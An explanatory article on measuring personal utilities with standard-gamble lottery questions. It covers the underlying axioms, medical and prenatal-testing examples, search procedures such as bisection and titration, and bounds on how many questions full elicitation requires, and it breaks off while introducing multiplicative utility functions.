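# Eliciting utilities with standard-gamble questions, and how many questions it takes

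## How a lottery question measures a utility

The standard gamble measures how much a person values the possible results of a decision. Decision theorists call these results *outcomes* and describe each in enough detail for the person to rank it against the others. An outcome's *utility* is a number expressing its value to the person. The person chooses between getting an outcome for certain and entering a lottery that gives something better with probability p and something worse with probability 1 − p. People tend to take the lottery when p is close to 1 and refuse it when p is close to 0. The p at which a person switches measures how good the certain outcome is to them.

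The idea goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who needed a numerical utility for their theory of games in the 1940s. Most economists at the time held that preferences could only rank outcomes. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, for example, the ranking doesn't show whether the step from milk to coffee is bigger than the step from coffee to tea. Von Neumann and Morgenstern pointed out that a gamble can show this. The person chooses between a cup of coffee and a coin toss that gives them either tea or milk. If they take the coffee, the step from milk to coffee is bigger.

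Decision analysts turned this into an interview technique with many variants. Farquhar (1982), in *Utility Assessment Methods*, reviewed about two dozen ways of assessing utilities, half of them new. Medicine also adopted the technique. Health economists use utilities to weight years of life by their quality, and the resulting unit, the quality-adjusted life year, lets them compare treatments for different diseases. Morimoto and Fukui (2007), in *Utilities Measured by Rating Scale, Time Trade-off, and Standard Gamble*, reviewed 164 articles from 1966 to 1999 and found that the standard gamble made up 29% of the utility measurements. The time trade-off, which asks how many years of life a person would give up for better health, made up 40%, and rating scales made up the rest. Computer scientists also have a use for the method, because a program that advises many patients can reuse the same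 medical probabilities but needs a new set of utilities for each patient (Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues, 2013, *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem*).

### The axioms

A lottery, in this theory, is any list of outcomes with probabilities that add up to one. Its expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities: if outcome xᵢ comes up with probability qᵢ, the expected utility is the sum of all the terms qᵢ·u(xᵢ). Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that whenever a person's preferences among lotteries satisfy certain axioms, there exist utilities such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The six axioms in *Utility Theory*, a set of university lecture slides, come to this in plain words:

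- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- Monotonicity: between two lotteries over the same pair of outcomes, she prefers the one with the larger chance of the better outcome.
- Continuity: if she strictly prefers one option to another, a small enough change in the probabilities does not reverse her preference.
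- Substitutability: she does not mind if a prize in a lottery gives way to another prize that she finds equally good.
- Decomposability: only the final chances matter, so a lottery whose prize is a ticket to a second lottery is as good as a single lottery with the same overall chances.

A common shorter list keeps completeness, transitivity and continuity and replaces the other three axioms with one, independence. People violate some of these axioms, as discussed later with the experiments. The following explanation shows what each axiom contributes if they all hold.

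The best and worst outcomes are called the *anchors*, and the *standard lottery* gives the best with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p. Suppose a person compares this lottery with an outcome x that she ranks between the anchors. She prefers the lottery at p = 1, where it is the best outcome, and x at p = 0, where the lottery is the worst. By monotonicity, her preference switches only once as p rises. If she still preferred x at the switching point, then by continuity she would also prefer x at a slightly higher p, so the switch would have to happen higher up. The same argument rules out her preferring the lottery there, since she would also prefer it at a slightly lower p. She therefore prefers neither at the switching point, and by completeness she is indifferent. That value of p is her *indifference probability* for x.

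The standard gamble cannot measure a utility if no value of p makes the two options equal for the person, and continuity rules this case out. For example, someone might refuse any risk of death, however small, to be rid of a mild headache, but accept a certain cure. He would keep the headache at every p below 1 and choose the cure at p = 1.

Uniqueness is easier to prove. If she were indifferent at both 0.80 and 0.85, those two standard lotteries would be equally good by transitivity, which would contradict monotonicity.

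With the anchors at utility 1 and 0, the utility of x follows in one line. She finds x and the standard lottery equally good, so they have the same expected utility:

u(x) = p·1 + (1 − p)·0 = p

Her indifference probability is the utility. Substitutability and decomposability are the axioms that allow anyone to calculate with it, as an example shows.

### A patient and two treatments

In *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures*, Robinson, Breckons and colleagues (2025) asked 302 members of the British public about life with a brain tumour. In the basic version of their question, respondents could choose ten years in a described state of health, followed by death, or a gamble that would lead to either ten years in perfect health or a painless death within a week.

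Suppose a woman with a chronic condition must choose between living with it and a gamble that ends in either a cure or death. She takes the gamble if the chance of a cure is 95% or 90%. At 80% she would rather live with the condition, and at 85% she cannot choose. Her utility for living with the condition is therefore 0.85, and the largest risk of death she would accept for a cure is 15%.

Her doctor offers two treatments. Surgery cures 90% of patients and kills 10%. A drug cures half of those who take it, leaves the other half as they were, and kills nobody.

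Surgery: 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.90

Drug: 0.50 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.85 = 0.925

She should take the drug. By her own account, living with the condition is exactly as good as a standard lottery with an 85% chance of a cure. Substitutability allows that lottery to replace "no change" in the description of the drug. Decomposability allows the chances to be multiplied out, so the drug is as good to her as a single gamble with a 92.5% chance of a cure and a 7.5% chance of death. Surgery offers the same two outcomes at 90% and 10%, so by monotonicity she should prefer the drug. A patient who switched at 0.70 would value the drug at only 0.85 and should choose surgery.

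### Zero, unit and other reference outcomes

The axioms do not single out the numbers 1 and 0. Replace every utility u by a + b·u, with b positive, and every expected utility E turns into a + b·E, which leaves the order of all lotteries as it was. Celsius and Fahrenheit stand in the same relation. An outcome with utility 0.8 is therefore not "twice as good" as one with 0.4, because moving the zero would change the ratio. Ratios of differences do survive the change of scale, and the indifference probability is one of them:

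p = (u(x) − u(worst)) / (u(best) − u(worst))

The probability of winning the best outcome at which a person is indifferent between the lottery and x gives the utility of x as a fraction of the distance from the worst anchor to the best. The anchors therefore have to be chosen before the first question.

It also means that figures from different anchors do not mix. In *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place*, a study of surgery to rebuild the breast, the interviewer could offer a good reconstruction for certain against a 95% chance of an excellent one and a 5% chance of a poor one. A patient who is indifferent at 0.90 on that scale has said nothing about where a good reconstruction lies between death and perfect health. To carry her answer over, an analyst needs the utilities of the two reference outcomes on the wider scale. For any better outcome a and worse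 outcome c, the general form is

u(x) = p·u(a) + (1 − p)·u(c)

and the simple u(x) = p is the special case where a and c are the anchors.

Sometimes only the general form makes sense. Robinson and colleagues also wanted utilities for single seizures, but few people can seriously weigh one bad day against immediate death. They therefore asked respondents first to value, in the ordinary way, a poor state of health that the researchers expected people to prefer to death. Respondents then compared a day with a seizure against a gamble between a day of perfect health and a day in that poor state. If a respondent gives the poor state a utility of 0.30 and is indifferent at p = 0.40 in the second stage, the seizure's utility is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.58. Analysts call this a *chained* gamble because the result of the second stage depends on the first. The average utilities in the study ranged from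 0.607 for a seizure in which the person stays aware to 0.522 for a tonic-clonic seizure, which involves full convulsions.

Farquhar describes another arrangement, in which the interviewer compares each outcome with a gamble between its immediate neighbours in the person's ranking. Suppose there are two outcomes between the anchors, y above x, and the person is indifferent both times when the chance of the better neighbour is 0.5. Then u(x) = 0.5·u(y) and u(y) = 0.5 + 0.5·u(x), so u(x) = 1/3 and u(y) = 2/3. Small imprecisions in the answers have little effect on the utilities, as long as the answers stay away from 0 and 1. But no single answer is a utility, so the analyst has to solve all the equations together.

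### Two forms of question

Everything so far has assumed that the person can report an indifference probability. An *indifference question* asks for that probability, the value of p at which the certain outcome and the standard lottery would be equally good. One answer gives one utility. A *yes/no gamble question* fixes p and asks which option the person prefers, so the answer bounds the utility from one side. When the woman in the example declines a gamble at 80%, her utility for the condition must be above 0.80, and when she accepts one at 90%, it must be below 0.90.

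Chajewska and colleagues regard the yes/no form as easier to answer because nobody has to come up with a number. That seems right, since few people know exactly what risk of death they would accept to be rid of an illness. But each yes/no answer contains less information, so "one question per outcome" holds only for the indifference form.

Farquhar separates three ways of getting from questions to a utility. An interviewer can ask for the indifference point directly, ask a series of yes/no gamble questions that closes in on it, or stop early with an upper and a lower bound, once these are tight enough to show which option the person should take. Most health surveys use the second method, according to Ternent and Tsuchiya's *A note on the expected biases in conventional iterative health state valuation protocols* (2012). These surveys hold the state of health constant and vary the gamble along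 a route set in advance. Robinson and colleagues instead showed the whole series at once, in a table of eleven gambles with the chance of death falling from 100% to 0% in steps of ten points. Filling in the table means answering eleven yes/no questions, though it may feel like one task.

### Three ways to search

The rule for choosing the next value of p is called the *search procedure*, and three are in common use. The table shows each one applied to the woman whose utility is 0.85. "Takes" means she accepts the gamble, and "keeps" means she prefers to live with her condition.

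| Question | Bisection | Titration | Ping-pong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00, takes | 1.00, takes | 1.00, takes |
| 2 | 0.50, keeps | 0.95, takes | 0.10, keeps |
| 3 | 0.75, keeps | 0.90, takes | 0.90, takes |
| 4 | 0.875, takes | 0.85, cannot choose | 0.20, keeps |
| 5 | 0.8125, keeps | | 0.80, keeps |
| Result | between 0.8125 and 0.875 | 0.85 | 0.85, the midpoint of 0.80 and 0.90 |

In bisection, the interviewer always asks about the middle of the range that is still open, so each answer halves it. The interviewer can continue as long as the respondent has a clear preference. Khanna, Frech and colleagues (2010) used bisection with 218 adults in Cincinnati for *Valuation of scleroderma and psoriatic arthritis health states by the general public*. Their software first offered a cure that was certain to work, to check that the person wanted one, and then varied the odds until the person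 was indifferent. On average, respondents would accept an 18% risk of death to escape mild psoriatic arthritis and a 52% risk to escape the severe form, so the mean utilities were 0.82 and 0.48.

Titration starts at one end of the scale and moves in small steps until the person's answer changes. Brazier and Dolan (2005), in *Evidence of preference construction in a comparison of variants of the standard gamble method*, used a paper form that listed the chances of success from 100 in 100 down to 0 in steps of five. Respondents ticked every gamble they were sure they would take, put a cross by every one they would refuse, and marked where they found it hardest to choose. The woman in the example would tick 100, 95 and 90, put crosses from 80 downwards and mark 85. If a respondent finds it hardest to choose across several values, the midpoint of those values counts as the answer.

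Ping-pong alternates between high and low values, closing in from both ends. The table follows the sequence that Brazier and Dolan describe, in which an interviewer shows the chances on a board as numbers and as a pie chart. This version produced the utilities for two widely used health questionnaires, the Health Utilities Index 3 and the SF-6D. Because it moves in tenths, everyone whose answer changes between 0.80 and 0.90 gets a utility of 0.85, so the woman's exact result in the table is partly luck. *Transhiatal vs extended transthoracic resection in oesophageal carcinoma* (de Boer, Stalmeier and colleagues, 2002) used finer steps, starting with a 100% chance of perfect health, then 0%, then 95%, and so on.

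The procedures differ in how many steps they need, and the number for titration depends heavily on the person's utility. For someone who satisfies the axioms, all the procedures should give the same utility, to within about the size of the steps. But Brazier and Dolan's respondents gave several health states higher values under titration than under ping-pong.

### When death is not the worst outcome

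The worked example assumed that death was the worst outcome. Analysts often deliberately put the person's own death at the bottom of the scale. For a decision about prenatal tests, Chajewska and colleagues put the pregnant woman's death at the bottom and a healthy pregnancy with a healthy baby at the top. They reasoned that women may differ in how bad they find the worst of the other outcomes, whereas death could be treated as equally bad for everyone.

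Not everyone considers death the worst outcome. *Development of a value-based scoring system for the MobQoL-7D* reports that 66% of the general public and 72% of people with impaired mobility preferred the worst state described by the MobQoL-7D, a mobility questionnaire, to being dead. For someone who thinks a state is worse than death, the ordinary question has no indifference probability between 0 and 1, because she would take the gamble even if it were certain to kill her. *Developing a Valuation Function for the Preference-Based Multiple Sclerosis Index* uses this as its test, classifying a state as worse than dead if the patient would accept a treatment with no chance of success.

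The usual repair is to turn the question round. Death becomes the certain option, and the gamble offers full health with probability p and the dreaded state s with probability 1 − p. At indifference

0 = p·1 + (1 − p)·u(s), and so u(s) = −p/(1 − p)

The utility calculated this way is correct, but it has no lower limit. An indifference probability of 0.5 gives −1 and one of 0.9 gives −9, so a few extreme answers could dominate the average of a whole survey. In the valuation survey behind *Use of Bayesian methods to model the SF-6D health state preference based data*, a state worse than death therefore received the value −p, where p is the indifference probability. This value cannot fall below −1, which limits the effect of extreme answers on the average, but it is no longer a utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. A respondent who answered 0.9 finds the gamble exactly as good as death,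 which has utility 0. But if the bad state is given −0.9, the gamble's expected utility is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.9) = 0.81 instead of 0.

The adjustment also changes the utilities of other states. Respondents in that survey valued five other states by gambles between perfect health and the "pits", the worst state the questionnaire can describe, and the researchers then used the value of the pits to convert those answers into utilities. If a person is indifferent between one of the five states and a gamble with a 0.6 probability of perfect health, the state's utility is 0.24 when the pits are valued at −0.9 and −3.0 when they are valued at −9.

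Averaging utilities across people creates a further difficulty. Jakubczyk (2022), in *What if 0 is not equal to 0?*, imagines two friends, Rachel and Ross. Rachel thinks the worst state of health is twice as far below full health as death is, so she gives it −1. Ross thinks death is twice as far below full health as the worst state is, so he gives the state 0.5. Their views are mirror images, yet the average is −0.25, which implies that the state is worse than death. Rachel's view has more weight because her utilities cover a wider range. Jakubczyk proposes rescaling each person's utilities so that the largest possible loss of health is the same size for everybody. Rachel's and Ross's views then balance out, and the worst state is on average as bad as death. In Polish time trade-off data, the change raised the average value of the worst state from −0.41 to −0.25.

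He is right to object to the usual practice, because writing 0 for death on two people's scales does not show that death is equally bad for both. But his own rule assumes that everyone's largest loss is equally bad, and no gamble offered to a single person could confirm that. The woman choosing between surgery and the drug can ignore this dispute because she is comparing only her own utilities.

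## Counting the questions that full elicitation needs

The woman choosing between surgery and a drug had one unknown utility, and one indifference question was enough to find it. Most decisions have more outcomes. *Full elicitation* means measuring the utility of every outcome, whatever decision the person faces. Chajewska and colleagues say this takes |O| indifference questions, where |O| is the number of outcomes in the set O. Their model of prenatal testing has 22 outcomes, so by this count full elicitation takes 22 questions.

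The exact number of utilities to elicit depends on how many of the two anchors are among the n outcomes. The anchors have utilities 1 and 0 by definition, so the analyst doesn't need to ask about them. If both are among the outcomes, n − 2 utilities remain. If only the best anchor is, because the analyst has added the person's own death as the worst, n − 1 remain. If neither is, all n remain. The calculations below assume that both anchors are among the outcomes, so 22 outcomes leave 20 utilities to find.

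They also assume that the person knows which outcomes are best and worst. If she doesn't, she can compare the 22 outcomes in 11 pairs, then find the best of the 11 winners and the worst of the 11 losers. That takes 11 + 10 + 10 = 31 comparisons.

### Why n − 2 indifference questions are necessary

Suppose an interviewer asks about one outcome at a time and assumes nothing about the utilities beyond the axioms. She could not reduce the number of questions by putting several unmeasured outcomes into one gamble, or by choosing each question based on earlier answers.

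Take two unknown utilities, u(x) and u(y). The interviewer offers y for certain against a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and x otherwise, and the person is indifferent at 0.5. This means

u(y) = 0.5 + 0.5·u(x)

Someone with u(x) = 0.2 and u(y) = 0.6 would give that answer, but so would someone with u(x) = 0.4 and u(y) = 0.7, so we need a second question to tell them apart.

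The same holds for any number n of outcomes. Indifference between two lotteries means that their expected utilities are equal. Expected utilities are weighted sums of utilities, so each answer gives one linear equation in the n − 2 unknown utilities. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, also write comparisons between lotteries as weighted sums of utilities, with the differences in probability as the weights.

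Suppose the interviewer stops after fewer than n − 2 answers, and the person's true utilities all lie strictly between 0 and 1. There are then fewer equations than unknowns, so the solutions include a line through the true utilities. A small enough step along this line gives a second set of utilities that satisfies every equation and still lies between 0 and 1, so a person with those utilities would have given the same answers.

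Adaptive questioning doesn't help. The interviewer knows nothing about either person at the start, so she asks both the same first question. They give the same answer, so she follows the same rule to the same second question, and so on. She ends with identical records for two people whose utilities differ.

The n − 2 questions are enough only if none of the equations follows from the others. For example, once an interviewer has measured x and y against the standard lottery, she can calculate the answer to a question that compares x with a gamble between y and the worst outcome. Asking that question would test the person's consistency without measuring anything new.

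*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) reaches an equivalent count for a different problem. A person accepts or rejects lotteries over m options, according to whether each lottery meets a fixed minimum standard. The procedure finds m − 1 switching points, which determine all the lotteries the person would accept. Counting the minimum standard as one more outcome gives n = m + 1 outcomes, so n − 2 is again m − 1.

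### Counting yes/no questions

No finite series of yes/no gamble questions can find every indifference probability exactly. Choo and colleagues prove a version of this for their own problem, using the fact that there are only countably many finite lists of yes/no answers but uncountably many numbers between 0 and 1. The interviewer therefore has to choose an interval width ε at which to stop. With ε = 0.05, the scale has 20 intervals, and she must find the one that contains each utility.

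Bisection halves the remaining range with every answer, so it takes log₂(1/ε) questions per outcome, rounded up. For ε = 0.05, log₂ 20 ≈ 4.32, so each outcome needs 5 questions, and 20 outcomes need 100.

Titration in steps of 0.05, from p = 0.95 down to 0.05, takes at most 19 questions per outcome, or 380 in total. If the utilities are spread evenly over the scale, the average is about 10.5 per outcome, or 209 in total. But titration from the top takes at most four questions when the utility is above 0.80, which is fewer than bisection. That matters in medicine, where many conditions are mild. Ping-pong with the same steps has the same maximum and average, but it is slowest for utilities in the middle of the scale.

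Counting the possible results shows how much a better method could save. A yes/no question has two possible answers, so q questions can produce at most 2^q different records. If each of 20 utilities can lie in any of 20 intervals, there are 20²⁰ possible results, and the interviewer needs a different record for each. This requires at least 20 × log₂ 20 = 86.4 questions, so 87. In general, the minimum is

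(n − 2)·log₂(1/ε)

This *information bound* applies to every kind of yes/no question, including direct comparisons between outcomes and choices between complicated lotteries. It also applies to adaptive interviews, because it depends only on the number of possible records.

Bisection comes close to the minimum number of questions, so no other search could save much more. It exceeds the minimum slightly because of rounding, since five answers could distinguish 32 intervals and there are only 20. An interviewer who always splits the remaining intervals as evenly as possible needs four questions for 12 of the 20 intervals and five for the other 8. If every interval is equally likely, this averages 4.4 questions per outcome, or 88 in total.

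The table gives the counts for two versions of the prenatal decision, one with 22 outcomes and one with 108, at a width of 0.05. Its last two rows are about rankings.

| | 22 outcomes | 108 outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities to find, and indifference questions needed | 20 | 106 |
| Yes/no questions by titration, at most | 380 | 2,014 |
| Yes/no questions by bisection, at most | 100 | 530 |
| Information bound | 87 | 459 |
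| Information bound if the ranking is known | 37 | 74 |
| Comparisons needed to find the ranking, at least | 62 | 565 |

### What a ranking saves and costs

Suppose the interviewer already knows how the person ranks the 20 outcomes between the anchors. An outcome cannot lie in a lower interval than one ranked below it, which rules out most of the 20²⁰ results. About 69 billion remain, the number of ways to spread 20 ranked outcomes over 20 intervals. This is slightly more than 2³⁶, so the bound falls from 87 questions to 37.

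A simple method almost reaches that bound. The interviewer starts with the highest-ranked outcome and a gamble at p = 0.95. If the person prefers the outcome, its utility is above 0.95, and the interviewer moves on to the next outcome with the same gamble. If the person prefers the gamble, the utilities of this outcome and all lower-ranked ones are below 0.95, so the interviewer lowers p to 0.90 and never needs to return to 0.95. Each answer either places an outcome or uses up one of the 19 gambles. The interview ends when all the outcomes are placed or all the gambles are used up, so it takes at most 20 + 19 − 1 = 38 questions.

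But the interviewer has to find the ranking first. Twenty outcomes can be ranked in 20! ways, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, and distinguishing them takes at least 62 comparisons. Adding the 38 gambles gives 100 questions, the same as bisection without a ranking. The ranking saves no questions because it also orders outcomes that end up in the same interval, which is information the interviewer doesn't need. With 106 outcomes between the anchors, the ranking alone takes at least 565 comparisons, while bisection can measure every utility in 530 questions.

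A ranking is still useful if it can be obtained without asking any questions. Chajewska and colleagues suggest that a program for prenatal advice could assume that women prefer a healthy baby to one with a severide disability. Even in this decision, some assumptions apply only to some women. The researchers expect that a woman who has miscarried will generally want to conceive again, but they would not assume this of a woman who has not miscarried.

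A ranking may also be worthwhile because, according to Chajewska and colleagues, it is much easier to say which of two outcomes is better than to weigh an outcome against a lottery. An interview with 62 comparisons and 38 gambles could therefore be less tiring than one with 100 gambles.

### What wrong answers cost

So far we have assumed that every answer agrees with the person's true utilities, but real answers often do not. Chen and Liu cite evidence that people who face the same risky choice twice choose the same option about 75–85% of the time.

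The rate of agreement between repeated answers differs from the share of correct answers. If each answer is wrong with probability r, independently of the others, the probability that two answers to the same question agree is (1 − r)² + r², because they agree when both are right or both are wrong. Agreement of 85% corresponds to an error rate of about 0.08, and agreement of 75% to about 0.15. An error rate of 0.1 is therefore realistic on average, and 0.2 is somewhat pessimistic.

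Information theory measures how much an unreliable answer is worth. A reliable answer to a well-chosen yes/no question provides one bit of information. An answer that is wrong with probability r provides at most 1 − H(r) bits, where

H(r) = −r·log₂ r − (1 − r)·log₂(1 − r)

At r = 0.1 this comes to 0.53 bits, and at r = 0.2 to 0.28. One wrong answer in ten destroys almost half the information because the interviewer can't tell which answer is wrong. If the results have to be almost certainly right, 20 utilities need an average of at least 163 questions at an error rate of 0.1 and 311 at 0.2, compared with the bound of 87 when there are no errors.

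*Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) compares searching to sending a message over a channel that sometimes flips a bit. The target's position is the message, and each question is one use of the channel. For a search among N positions, an average of about log₂ N/(1 − H(r)) questions is both necessary and sufficient when N is large. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves a lower bound of this form for searches that may fail with probability δ. Allowing these failures multiplies the number of questions needed by roughly 1 − δ.

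In ordinary bisection, one wrong answer early on permanently excludes the correct half of the scale. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) describes a method by Horstein that avoids this. The interviewer keeps a probability for each interval and asks about the median, the point with half the probability on each side. After each answer, she updates the probabilities without reducing any of them to zero.

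With 20 intervals and an error rate of 0.1, each interval starts with a probability of 5%, and the first gamble is at p = 0.50. If the person declines it, each of the ten upper intervals rises to 9% and each of the ten lower ones falls to 1%. The median is now near 0.72, so the interviewer next asks about 0.70, the nearest multiple of 0.05, whereas bisection would use 0.75. If the first answer was a mistake, later answers can still move the estimate back to the lower half.

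Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, quote a guarantee that Burnashev and Zigangirov proved in 1974 for searches of this kind. The average number of questions needed to find one of N positions, with a probability of at most δ of ending in the wrong place, is no more than

(log₂ N + log₂(1/δ) + log₂((1 − r)/r)) / (1 − H(r))

For 20 intervals and δ = 0.05, this gives about 22 questions per outcome at an error rate of 0.1 and 38 at 0.2. An interview about 20 outcomes would then take up to 445 or 766 questions on average, and one of the 20 utilities might still end up in the wrong interval.

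In a search this short, repeating questions can do better than that guarantee. Suppose the interviewer uses bisection but repeats each question until the person gives the same answer three times. At an error rate of 0.1, this takes at most 17 questions per outcome on average, or 332 for 20 outcomes, and the search ends in the wrong interval about 4% of the time. Gretta and Price's experiments also support using simple methods for small problems. Their algorithm used fewer questions than repetition in searches among at least 1,000 positions, but two earlier algorithms did worse than repetition in practice, despite their better theoretical guarantees.

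These calculations assume that a person's mistakes are independent. This is doubtful for repeated questions, because someone who remembers her first answer may give it again, and someone who has misunderstood the gamble will make the same mistake every time.

They also assume that all questions are equally difficult. According to Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, answers are most reliable far from the indifference point and least reliable right next to it. Chen and Liu's model of choice has this property. If the better option has an expected utility d higher than the other, the person chooses the worse one with probability

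1 / (1 + e^(d/σ))

where σ measures how inconsistent the person is. Someone who makes a mistake 10% of the time when d = 0.2 will make one only 1% of the time when d = 0.4, but 37% of the time when d = 0.05. An answer with a 37% chance of being wrong provides about a twentieth of a bit. Bisection moves towards the indifference point, so its last questions are usually of this kind.

High precision therefore takes many more questions than the simple count gives. With perfect answers, halving ε takes one more question per outcome. For searches in which errors become more common near the target, Gretta and Price cite a result of Karp and Kleinberg that the number of questions grows with the inverse square of the margin. The margin here is the distance of the answer probabilities from an even split. Close to indifference, this distance is roughly proportional to the difference in utility, so halving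 ε takes about four times as many questions.

### How outcomes multiply, and how long the interview takes

Prenatal testing shows how quickly a decision can acquire a hundred outcomes. Chajewska and Koller (2000), in *Utilities as Random Variables*, describe each outcome by five attributes:

- the test: none, chorionic villus sampling (an early test with a higher risk of miscarriage) or amniocentesis
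- the fetus: unaffected or with Down's syndrome
- loss of the pregnancy: none, miscarriage or termination
- what the woman knows about the fetus: nothing, something accurate or something inaccurate
- a later successful pregnancy: yes or no

Multiplying the options gives 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 108 outcomes. Some combinations are impossible or very unlikely. After removing these and simplifying, Chajewska and Koller are left with 66. Chajewska, Koller and Parr put the remainder at more than 70. One more yes/no attribute would double the original 108 to 216. This is a simplified model with one disease and two tests, while the full model has six diseases and four tests.

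Chajewska and Koller report that interviews in this field cover around 10 outcomes per hour. The figure comes from Miriam Kuppermann, whose study of pregnant women supplied their data. At that pace, 20 utilities take two hours, the 64 that remain after pruning take more than six, and 106 take more than ten and a half.

Few patients would sit through ten hours of questions about miscarriage and disability, and their answers would probably get worse. Several practitioners told Chajewska and Koller that inconsistent answers become much more likely after the first few questions because people get tired. Kuppermann's shorter interview asked women to value 22 outcomes by two methods, the standard gamble and a rating scale, and even then Chajewska and Koller could use complete interviews from only 51 of the 70 women.

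The pace varies widely with the subject. *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization* (Hui and Boutilier, 2008) measured how people value automatic suggestions for formatting text in PowerPoint. There were 18 outcomes, including both anchors, and the researchers bisected the range for each utility until it was no wider than 0.1. That takes at most four questions for each of the 16 utilities between the anchors, or 64 in total. The 13 participants who only read and thought about the options needed 30 minutes on average, or 32 utilities per hour.

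Another eight participants tried both options before each answer, completing 20 small formatting tasks per question. They needed two hours over two sessions, so the rate fell to eight utilities per hour. The figure of ten an hour therefore applies to prenatal decisions, where each outcome takes time to explain and is hard to think about, and not to standard gambles in general.

Faster interviews would not solve the problem of a growing number of attributes, and aiming only for a good decision does not guarantee a short interview. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) proves a lower bound for choosing the option with the highest total utility for two people. Each person's utility is always 0 or 1 and never falls when an objective improves, but is otherwise arbitrary. Even then, finding the best option can require an amount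 of information that grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

### Three ways to lower the count

An interviewer can search for each utility more efficiently by using bisection instead of titration, which reduces the maximum for 20 outcomes from 380 yes/no questions to 100. The information bound leaves little room for further improvement, and she still has to find the same number of utilities however efficiently she searches.

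Assumptions about the utilities can reduce that number. For instance, if a utility function is a sum of parts that each depend on only a few attributes, the interviewer needs to measure only the parts. In an example by Chajewska, Koller and Parr, this reduces 108 numbers to 27. If the assumption is wrong for a particular person, her calculated utilities will be wrong too, even if she answers carefully.

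Knowledge about other people can shorten each search instead. Suppose earlier interviews suggest a range of width 0.2 for each utility. Bisection then needs two questions to narrow the range to 0.05, so 20 outcomes take 40 questions instead of 100. An interviewer who doesn't want to rely on the earlier interviews can test both ends of each range first, which brings the total to 80 if every range is right. Choo and colleagues analyse a more flexible version for their problem. The search starts from a guess and takes longer the further the guess is from the truth, but it always reaches the correct answer. Even with a very bad guess, it takes at most a constant factor more questions than a search without one.

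The third way is to avoid measuring the whole utility function. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) describes complete information about preferences as burdensome to collect and, in most cases, unnecessary for finding the best option. The woman choosing between surgery and the drug, for example, needs to know only whether her utility for living with the condition is above 0.80. The lower bounds for full elicitation do not apply here, because the interviewer does not have to distinguish between utility functions that lead to the same choice.

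Calling an interview "adaptive" can obscure which of these methods reduces the number of questions. Bisection is adaptive because each gamble depends on the last answer, but it still measures every outcome. Chajewska, Koller and Parr's adaptive interview also uses the utilities of earlier patients, switches between outcomes and stops once the expected loss from a wrong recommendation is small. A better search alone could reduce 100 questions only to about 87, so if this interview asks fewer questions than bisection, most of the saving must come from what it assumes about the patient and what it leaves unmeasured.

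## Fewer questions when the utility function has structure

Full elicitation needs n − 2 indifference questions because the axioms do not connect one outcome's utility to another's. An interviewer may know exactly how bad a woman would find a miscarriage after amniocentesis and still know nothing about how she would value one without any test. Most people would guess that the two are close. *Independence assumptions* make such guesses precise. Each requires the person to be indifferent between certain lotteries. If she is, her utility function has a simpler form, and fewer numbers determine it.

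These assumptions apply to outcomes that consist of several attributes. With m attributes and k levels of each, there are k^m outcomes, so an interview without these assumptions needs k^m − 2 indifference questions.

### Additive functions

In an *additive* utility function, each attribute contributes its own amount, whatever the levels of the others:

u(x) = λ₁·v₁(x₁) + λ₂·v₂(x₂) + … + λₘ·vₘ(xₘ)

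The *local value* vᵢ is 1 for the attribute's best level and 0 for its worst. The *scaling constant* λᵢ is the utility gained by moving that attribute from worst to best. The scaling constants add up to 1, because the best outcome has utility 1.

Boutilier's university slides, *2534 Lecture 3*, use cars as an example. The scaling constants are 0.2 for colour, 0.3 for body type and 0.5 for power. Red and two doors are the best levels, and 280 horsepower, in a range from 150 to 350, has a local value of 0.7. A red two-door car with 280 horsepower therefore has a utility of 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85.

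A person's utility function is additive exactly when she is indifferent between any two lotteries that give each attribute the same probabilities. This is a strong condition. Suppose a pregnant woman cares about having a baby from this pregnancy and having another one later. In one lottery, a coin toss decides whether she has both children or neither. In the other, she has exactly one child, and the coin toss decides whether it is now or later. Each child has a 50% chance in both lotteries, so additivity requires her to be indifferent. But a woman who most fears having no child at all would choose the second lottery.

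The sum follows from this indifference in two steps. Write w for the worst level of each attribute. Equal expected utilities mean that

½·u(x₁, x₂) + ½·u(w₁, w₂) = ½·u(x₁, w₂) + ½·u(w₁, x₂)

The worst outcome, (w₁, w₂), has utility 0, so u(x₁, x₂) = u(x₁, w₂) + u(w₁, x₂). The interviewer can calculate the utility of any combination from the utilities of outcomes that differ from the worst in only one attribute.

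Each attribute has k − 2 levels between its best and worst, and the last scaling constant follows from the others by subtraction. That leaves m(k − 2) + (m − 1) = m(k − 1) − 1 numbers to find.

### Multiplicative functions

*Utility independence* is a weaker condition. It requires that preferences among lotteries over one attribute, with all the others held fixed, do not depend on the values of those other attributes. If a buyer finds a blue two-door car as good as a gamble with a 70% chance of a red one and a 30% chance of a grey one, she must also find a blue estate as good as the same gamble between a red estate and a grey one. But colour can still matter more to her in a two-door car than in an estate, which an additive utility function rules out.

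Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, gives a theorem for three or more attributes. Choose one attribute. It must be utility independent of all the others, and the person's trade-offs between it and each other attribute must not depend on the levels of the rest. Her utility function is then either additive or *multiplicative*:

1 + K·u(x) = (1 + K·λ₁·v₁(x₁)) × … × (1 + K·λₘ·vₘ(xₘ))

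For two attributes, it is enough that each is utility independent of the other, and the formula becomes

u(x) = λ₁·v₁ + λ₂·v₂ + K·λ₁·λ₂·v₁·v₂

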